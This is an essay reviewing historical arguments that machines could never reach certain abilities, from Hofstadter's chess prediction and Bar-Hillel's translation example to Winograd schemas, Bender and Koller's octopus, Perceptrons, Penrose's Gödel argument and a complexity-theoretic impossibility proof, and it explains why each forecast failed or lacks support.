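In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and formal systems, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Any program that could would be generally intelligent, and it might turn down a game: "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter believed machines could be intelligent, since he regarded the brain as a physical object that a computer could in principle simulate. But he thought general intelligence would have to come before unbeatable chess, or along with it.

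One of his two reasons came from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Strong players rely on recognising patterns, as Newell and Simon also noted, whereas programs relied on search. Hearst argued that a program without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts would never reach the level of the best players. The best programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs, which seemed to support his argument.

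Hofstadter's other reason was his theory that intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", meaning to stop following the rules of an activity and look at it from outside. A chess player does this by noticing that an opponent always panics when short of time and deciding to play slowly. Hofstadter thought a program with this ability could not be confined to chess, because it could step back from chess altogether.

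Kasparov lost the opening game of his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, but won the match. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reread Hofstadter's book soon afterwards. He wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979 and that events had now disproved it. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis also thought that the match supported Hofstadter's deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses.

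That support lasted about a year, until an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Friedel recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026) that this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play. Few experts had expected it so soon. After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott, who had warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, told his introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

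Deep Blue's speed came from 30 linked computers with 16 specialised chess chips in each. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), also credit its success to a complex method of scoring positions, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which make the machine look further ahead along some lines than others. None of this let Deep Blue step back from chess. Its engineers took ways of judging a position from chess books, added others to cover every known weakness of computer play, and left room for more in case opponents found new weaknesses. Hofstadter may have been right that somebody had to look at the game from outside, but the engineers could do this instead of the program.

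Hofstadter had conceded the point about chess before Kasparov lost. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a 1996 New York Times report, which also appeared as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. Simon, who had predicted a computer champion by 1967, said in the same report that he had expected machines to match people through selectivity, not brute force, but he was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking. They agreed about what the machine did, but Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought, while Simon accepted that thought could take an unfamiliar form. On either view, a program could become champion without being able to discuss poetry.

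Hofstadter then made a similar claim about music and literature, saying that they require a soul. David Cope's composing program cast doubt on this claim too. Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas at the Eastman School of Music, one by Chopin and one by the program, and many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the real Chopin. In 2014 he told Google researchers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he was describing the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic.

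General ability does not guarantee good chess either. Language models can discuss poetry at length, but when Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had 13 of them play more than 800 games in *ChessArena*, none beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the models rely on pattern recognition, much as people do. They do not calculate millions of positions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that specialised chess programs would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". So Hearst was right that human players and computers choose moves differently, but wrong about which method would produce the stronger machine. Language models may well catch up, since Liu and colleagues substantially improved a small one by training it on chess.

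### The box in the pen

In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about $3 million a year, and many of its researchers felt that a working system was very close. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this an illusion. He thought that a machine working with a human editor could soon be commercially useful, but he believed he had something close to a proof that fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

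The argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), and depends on a very short story. Little John was looking for his toy box and finally found it. "The box was in the pen." John was very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. He then reasoned as follows:

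1. Anyone who knows English sees at once that the box was in a playpen. A translator has to see it too, because most languages have different words for the two things.
2. The surrounding words are not enough to tell a machine this. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that one can determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, for whom people write texts in the first place, and that Weaver had transferred it to computers without an argument.
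3. What the reader adds is knowledge about the world. Toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.
4. Machines do not have this knowledge, and nobody can give it to them.
5. So no "existing or imaginable program" will work out which pen is meant, and a translation service that promises human quality will always need a human editor.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded by asking why nobody could give the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". One reason he gave was that people know infinitely many facts, in the sense that someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making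 a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if a machine sometimes mistranslates without warning, an editor has to check every page. He also warned against using early progress to judge how much work remained. He thought the last 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few per cent could never be done.

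Bar-Hillel's premise about readers is clearly true. His premise that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of sizes has also held up fairly well. A programmer could write a special rule for this one sentence, but Bar-Hillel pointed out that it would be useless for the next example. The systems that now choose correctly in sentence after sentence are language models, which can also answer a direct question about whether a toy box fits inside a fountain pen. They seem to have the knowledge he thought the task required, or at least something that serves the same purpose.

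Bar-Hillel was wrong to assume that machines could not get this knowledge. He was thinking of an encyclopaedia that somebody would have to write, and Lenat's decades of work on Cyc suggest that he was right to be pessimistic about that approach. He did not consider that a machine might extract the knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes. This partly supports Weaver. The text around "pen" in John's story doesn't settle the word's meaning, even if that text is a whole long book. But other documents contain huge numbers of sentences about boxes, toys, playpens and ink, and a network trained on those can use what it learned to interpret the story, as a human reader does. The network also doesn't need to store the infinite list of facts about chairs, because it computes an answer when somebody asks.

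The demonstration remained convincing for a long time. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), a thesis on programs that choose between a word's meanings, still endorsed Bar-Hillel's verdict on the pen sentence. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Researchers were still working on the problem in *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023).

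Current language models correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example about John's box. They also translate ordinary prose between widely spoken languages about as well as the average qualified translator, which was Bar-Hillel's standard. They are weaker in languages with little written text to learn from, and publishers and courts still pay people to check translations where a mistake would have serious consequences. In the appendix, Bar-Hillel mostly claims that machines would not reach his standard in the foreseeable future, which was correct for about sixty years. His stronger claim, that the standard was not attainable "altogether", was false.

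### Trophies, suitcases and common sense

A translator also has to work out what pronouns refer to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, which is masculine in French, so the translation needs *il*. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, which is feminine, and the translation needs *elle*. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed testing translation programs on such sentence pairs.

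The AI researcher Hector Levesque had introduced such pairs in 2011 as a replacement for Turing's test. He called them Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In that example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, advocated it. "They" means the councillors if the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators if it is "advocated". A program is given one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, and picks between two possible answers. Guessing scores 50 per cent, while people score around 95 per cent.

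In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued carefully that the test required common sense. They excluded pairs that a program could solve by matching words. They rejected a sentence about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also rejected one about a racing car that overtakes a school bus because it is going "fast", since any collection of text would associate racing cars with speed. The two versions of a sentence had different answers, so any clue they shared, such as word order, would be wrong for one of them. They concluded that a large body of English text would probably not help much. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators, and inferred that a program would need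 background knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

For several years the results supported them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history. Six programs entered a competition in 2016 with 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 per cent. Most of the others contained hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 programs built on BERT, an early language model from Google, still did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent on the same set. Both used language models trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on further pronoun examples. In 2020 GPT-3 scored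 88.6 per cent on the original schemas with no extra training, only some examples in its input.

Hofstadter predicted this in February 2011, when he wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that resolved the pronouns without any understanding. He had made the opposite prediction about chess three decades earlier, and seems to have learned from that mistake. Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to create or promote the challenge, say that he and other early doubters were right. They advise against assuming that a machine must do a task the same way people do.

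They therefore count the schemas as a task that machines did without the ability it was supposed to need. They have some good evidence. About 14 per cent of the 273 sentences turned out to be solvable by simple word association. When another team tightened the scoring and removed accidental clues, the language models did significantly worse. But Kocijan and colleagues note that this team studied models trained specifically on the task, and that its analysis does not extend to models that learned only from general text.

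Their verdict also looks less secure now. They suggested that a better test of common sense would be to have a machine read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. They use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones when they plan, explain and write programs, as well as when they interpret pronouns. They still make odd mistakes, but it seems likely that the programs of 2019 interpreted most of the pronouns correctly with only fragments of common sense, and that the same method, at a larger scale, later supplied much of the rest of it. If so, the creators of the challenge were too confident about what a pronoun test could prove, and wrong that a large body of text would be little help.

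### The octopus and "three plus five equals"

As language models were becoming impressive, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it has. They defined form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. These intents are what speakers want to get across, and they concern something outside language. Understanding, in their account, is working out the intent from the expression. They used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains expressions but not intents, so they thought it could not learn the relation between them.

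They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

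This thesis about meaning is hard to test, but Bender and Koller also drew conclusions about behaviour. They wrote that a system that learns only from form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In one thought experiment, a model has read all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They said that this model could not execute a program. They also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One of its replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the shop.

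Bender and Koller's simplest experiment was to have GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". Their necessity claim has an unusually clear test. They argued that arithmetic requires a system to connect words to something outside language, that a pure language model cannot do this, and that it therefore will not do sums.

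OpenAI had already published a test of the claim by the time Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that they used, but its training was of the same kind, predicting text and nothing else. The researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each type, after a few worked examples in its input, and counted only exact answers:

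| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 98.9% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 94.2% |
| Adding or subtracting four-digit numbers | 25–26% |
| Adding or subtracting five-digit numbers | 9–10% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

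The low scores in the table show that GPT-3 had not mastered arithmetic, but it could do much harder sums than "three plus five", and it had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found only 0.8 per cent of the additions and 0.1 per cent of the subtractions. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is an error of calculation rather than recall. Size made a large difference. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit problems right.

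These results undermine one step in the argument. Bender and Koller considered whether the octopus might learn to keep giving good replies without learning meaning, but rejected this because people always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They left out the possibility that a system could learn a procedure from examples and apply it to new cases. GPT-3 learned at least part of such a procedure for addition. Bar-Hillel left out the same possibility in his argument about the chairs.

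Bender and Koller also argued from how children learn language. Whereas Noam Chomsky held that children need inborn rules, they cited evidence that children learn by interacting with people who are attending to the same things. Dutch children who choose to watch German television, for example, do not pick up German. They concluded that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. Kocijan and colleagues later warned against this kind of inference from human methods to machine methods. A child watching television hears a tiny fraction of the language that a language model is trained on, and does not predict every next word.

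As of 2026, language models reliably do school arithmetic, often by writing out the steps or running a short program, and give sensible advice about bears. AI systems also prove important new theorems. Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that these are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because developers now also train them on people's feedback, on tasks with checkable answers and often on images, and let them run programs and see the results. Bender and Koller explicitly said that data of this kind might teach a system some meaning. The reply is correct, so today's best systems do not refute the impossibility thesis.

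It does not save the prediction about sums, because GPT-3 had none of this extra training. A defender could still say that ordinary text contains many sums with their answers, and that these connect the words to arithmetic in a way that pure form does not. Bender and Koller discussed a similar case, in which programmers store tests alongside their code that state what a program should output for a given input. They accepted that a model could in principle learn what the code means from these tests, but said its developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums. If the sums in its training text are only form, then a system can learn to add from form alone. Counting them as more than form would mean counting much of what people write the same way, and the thesis would then apply to hardly any real language model.

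The other reply is that the thesis was always about meaning, not performance. On this view, a machine might do everything an English speaker does and still not understand a word, as Searle said of the Chinese room. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) defends a different idea of meaning, in which a concept gets much of its content from its relations to other concepts, so a system could have some of that content without any contact with the things words refer to. No test score will settle that dispute, and without a prediction about performance, the thesis is too vague to judge as a forecast of what machines will do.

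Bender and Koller came close to making this retreat themselves. They noted that researchers had begun to build translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translations. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they wrote, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, rather than saying they would then give up the conclusion. Bar-Hillel had thought it too obvious to need much defence that translation does require understanding.

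## Theorems about simplified machines read as limits on real ones

Some sceptics have based their arguments on theorems rather than on examples like Bar-Hillel's sentence about a toy box or Bender and Koller's story about an octopus. A theorem with a correct proof is beyond reasonable dispute, but it covers only the machine defined by its premises, which is usually simpler or more perfect than real ones. Anyone who uses the theorem to forecast what real machines will do assumes that these differences don't matter. In several well-known cases the mathematics was correct but this assumption was wrong, or at least unsupported.

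### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a "retina" of 400 sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Each of its 512 association units received signals from up to 40 sensors, and these units fed eight output units. The connections from sensors to association units were fixed, so training adjusted only the connections to the outputs. Researchers now call a machine with one adjustable layer a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the adjustable connections could classify a set of patterns correctly, his training rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

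In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what these machines can and cannot do. The usual illustration of their limits is a function called exclusive-or. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single output unit receives the inputs through connections of strength *a* and *b*, adds up what arrives, and gives 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or it must satisfy four conditions:

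1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *a* > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *b* > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. By the first condition *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of numbers works, and training cannot find one. By contrast, strengths of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 compute the function "and", which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1.

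Exclusive-or alone would not have troubled Rosenblatt much, because an association unit that took input from both points could have computed it. The book's more serious results are about large retinas. Minsky and Papert thought a perceptron was interesting only if it combined many small, local observations, so they asked how much of the retina a single association unit would have to take input from. For parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, they proved that at least one unit must take input from the whole retina. For connectedness, which means telling whether the lit points form one figure or several, the number of points a unit must take input from grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100-by-100 retina, units would need input from many hundreds of points each.

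They had a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small circle of the retina. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. No unit's circle covers both ends. To classify the single changes correctly, the units at each end must add enough to push the total over the threshold when that end changes. When both ends change, both amounts are added and the total is higher still, so the machine wrongly classifies the two pieces as a single figure. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

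Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program can check connectedness with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people, like perceptrons, are bad at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart. This was a fair point about the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it was less helpful to anyone who wanted a useful machine. Rosenblatt had already admitted in 1962 that separating a figure from its background was one of the "most baffling impediments" to further progress.

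### The guess about more layers

These theorems do not apply to networks with more than one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert discussed those networks in one short passage near the end of the book. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would "carry over to the many-layered version", and they thought it important to test their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines. Readers later remembered the claim that neural networks were a dead end, but Minsky and Papert had presented it as a conjecture.

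Nobody doubted that extra layers could compute more. J. K. Hawkins had explained this in a 1961 review, using exclusive-or as his example. Exclusive-or needs only one additional unit, a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives both inputs at strength 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes "and". The output unit receives each input at strength 1 and the hidden unit at strength −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

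| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A person chose those numbers, and researchers had not yet found a way for a network to learn them through training. In a single-layer perceptron, every adjustable connection leads straight to the output, so a wrong answer shows which way to shift each one. In a network with hidden units, someone must first work out what those units should have done, and the training examples don't include that. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University could train the first layer of a two-layer network only if the second layer was fixed in advance. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training both. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed.

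Backpropagation solved the problem with two changes. The first was to replace the threshold with a smooth curve. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in one connection usually leaves the answer the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. With a smooth curve, every tiny change in a connection makes a tiny change in the output. The second was to use the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each connection contributes to the error. The calculation starts at the output, where the error is known, and moves back one layer at a time. For each hidden unit, it takes every unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies that unit's contribution to the error by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. One backward pass yields a correction for every connection, however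 many layers the network has.

Several researchers worked out versions of this method in the 1960s and 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It lacks the guarantee that Rosenblatt proved for his rule, because it can get stuck at a poor setting, but it usually works in practice. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) describes a small multilayer network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training examples, or 558 for each of the four cases. Papert wondered which was more remarkable, that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

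Papert leaned towards the second view. One theorem in *Perceptrons* showed that learning two tasks in the same network can be harder than learning each separately, by an arbitrarily large factor. He suspected that multilayer networks would have the same problem, and warned that the new research might be "built on quicksand", because its experiments were tiny and no theory showed that the results would hold at realistic sizes. He expected networks to "scale very badly". His demand for a theory was reasonable, but his forecast was false. Developers use backpropagation to train today's language models, which have many layers and billions of parameters and have generally improved as they have grown. The 1969 judgement that multilayer networks would be sterile was false for the same reason.

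### Whether the book ended the research

Popular histories often say that *Perceptrons* halted research on neural networks for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book, which "put a stop to those". Papert, more defensive, admitted to some hostility and to believing that people were wasting money on perceptrons, but pointed out that more than half the book is about things perceptrons can do.

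Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found that the decline was well under way by the mid-1960s, too early to fit the popular story well. In about 1965, Widrow's group turned to adaptive antennas and telephone equipment, where a single trainable unit was already useful. The Stanford Research Institute group ran short of money at about the same time, hired Minsky's former student Bertram Raphael to teach them the programming language LISP, and began to build Shakey. Marvin Denicoff, who helped distribute research money at the US Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. Nils Nilsson, who worked on both the neural network and Shakey, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the decline happened mainly because no one could train multilayer networks.

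But the book's arguments had been around for years. In 1961 Minsky wrote that perceptrons could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", and he and Rosenblatt argued about it in public for years. Minsky also advised the Stanford Research Institute a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". So Minsky may have contributed to the decline of the mid-1960s, even if the book, published in 1969, came too late to do so.

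Olazaran argues that nothing in the evidence compelled researchers to abandon neural networks, and that the symbolic side won because it had more money, computers and allies. Money and computers did matter, but Olazaran gives too little weight to the training problem, which at least three groups badly wanted to solve and could not. Their failure was probably the main reason researchers abandoned neural networks. *Perceptrons* then gave funders and students a respectable reason not to try again, and Rosenblatt, who might have answered it, died in a boating accident in 1971.

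The decline also helped the case for symbolic AI. When Newell and Simon defended the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1975, they counted the lack of a precise rival hypothesis as evidence for it. Olazaran points out that this lack was partly a result of the perceptron dispute. Theorems about single-layer machines had thus indirectly supported a general theory of intelligence.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

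Minsky and Papert's machine was too simple to stand for real neural networks. The machine in the best-known argument against AI from mathematical logic is too perfect to stand for a real computer. Lucas's version was that a mathematician can see the truth of a sentence that the machine's formal system cannot prove. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One of his versions is about programs that never stop running:

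1. Suppose that a procedure *A* contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program never stops. Given a program and an input, *A* halts only if it has established that this program runs for ever on this input. Assume that *A* never makes a mistake.
2. Number all the programs, and have *A* examine each program as it runs on its own number. This examination depends on a single number, so it is itself one of the programs on the list. Call it program *k*.
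3. Now run program *k* on the number *k*. If it halted, *A* would have established that program *k* never halts on *k*, although it had just done so. *A* makes no mistakes, so program *k* runs for ever.
4. We have now established that program *k* runs for ever on *k*, which *A* cannot do. So *A* did not contain all our methods after all.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any procedure that they could know to be free of error. He then argued that mathematical understanding depends on some physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate, and he looked for that process in quantum physics. Unlike Searle, he expected any machine without understanding to behave differently in some way from a person who had it, which makes his theory testable.

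The weak point is the assumption that *A* never makes a mistake. Without it, the argument proves only that *if* *A* is free of error, then program *k* runs for ever. A machine can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed of this kind of argument in 1960. The mathematician can prove more than the machine only by knowing that *A* is free of error, and nobody could know this about a trained network with billions of parameters. Language models do make mistakes, as mathematicians do. Turing had already said in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

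Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument is about what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. But this replaces real mathematicians with an ideal one, whose abilities nobody has observed.

The argument also assumes a machine with unlimited time. Gödel's theorem limits what a system could prove even if it worked through every consequence of its axioms. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, therefore class it among the limits on achieving perfect certainty by deduction, and they warn that some impossibility theorems carry implicit assumptions that restrict their use. Mathematicians mostly work on statements that can be settled from the standard axioms, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from settling any of these, although finding the proofs is hard.

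By late 2026, AI systems had found many such proofs, including some for well-known problems that had been open for decades. If Penrose's theory implies that computers will be visibly worse than people at mathematical discovery, events have contradicted it.

These successes do not affect Gödel's theorem. Some AI systems write their proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed formal rules, and Lean cannot accept a proof of the sentence that Gödel's method would construct for those same rules. Penrose's defenders can therefore still say that people can recognise that a new axiom is true when the existing ones are not enough, and that these successes do not test this ability. A machine that proposed a new axiom, and gave reasons that persuaded mathematicians to adopt it, would be much better evidence on that point than another proof from existing axioms. His defenders can also say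 that the machines proved their theorems without understanding them. That may be true, but it is Searle's position, and it abandons Penrose's expectation of an observable difference between people and machines.

### A proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

Theorems about learning have inspired similar forecasts. Some linguists and statisticians drew pessimistic conclusions from E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem about learning grammars, or from bounds on how much data a network needs. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where they set out to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

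They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person. The standard is very low. A program that picks at random will look human with probability *H*/*B*, where *B* is the number of possible behaviours and *H* is the number that a person might show in a given situation. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat this by a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, provided it does not shrink too fast. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

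The proof relies on another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone is given a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Computer scientists take this to mean that no method can do it in general without a running time that soon becomes impossibly long. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

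1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her low standard.
2. Give it examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there was nothing to find.
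5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that an AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" and argue that these systems' errors cannot stay small. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it "critically enough". This makes the forecast hard to refute, because any test that a machine passes can be dismissed as too easy.

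Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the argument, which uses one symbol for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, the symbol stands for the pattern of human behaviour. In the second step of the proof, it has to stand for any source of examples that a fast program could generate, including ones that resemble nothing a person has ever done. A method that learned human behaviour very well might be useless on those, in which case there is no contradiction. The theorem does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists had known results of this kind since the 1980s.

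Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with simpler tasks. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. These tasks are learnable because the examples have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English seldom produce random letters.

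Van Rooij and colleagues thought their result, if anything, understated the difficulty, since real engineers have worse data than their imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia. But although their idealisation gives her some advantages, it also makes her job much harder by requiring her method to work on every possible pattern. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular puzzle hard because some puzzles of its kind are hard. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

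Even apart from this gap, the theorem describes what happens as situations grow in complexity without limit, and it does not specify the size at which the trouble starts. At the sizes found in ordinary conversation, language models already meet Dr Ingenia's standard easily, since their replies are usually ones a person might have given, whereas random strings would be gibberish. The forecast that human-level AI will not arrive within the next few decades is still unsettled, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

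### Transformers that write out their steps

Guerzhoy considers repairing the argument by claiming that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns no machine could learn. He replies that people do long calculations with pen and paper, and that learning to imitate them may be easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. Written steps also change what a language model can compute.

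Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of network that produces each word or part of a word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved a limit on how well a simplified transformer can compute parity, the task that perceptrons had failed. In his version, each component that gathers information from the text looks at one position at a time. However many layers such a machine has, it cannot tell odd from even on inputs beyond some length. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later set the parameters of a more realistic transformer by hand so that it computed parity, so Hahn's strictest limit came from the simplification.

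William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more robust limit in 2023. They allowed a transformer to draw on all positions at once, but restricted how precisely it could store numbers. They showed that a circuit whose depth stays the same regardless of input length can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. If a widely held conjecture about these circuits is true, the transformer cannot do some tasks in one pass where each step depends on the one before, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

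The theorem is about a model that has to answer in a single pass, so it does not show that language models cannot follow long chains of reasoning. If a model writes out intermediate steps, it can read them on later passes. To find the parity of 1011, it can go through the digits and write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, and combining those two is exclusive-or, which a network with one hidden unit can compute.

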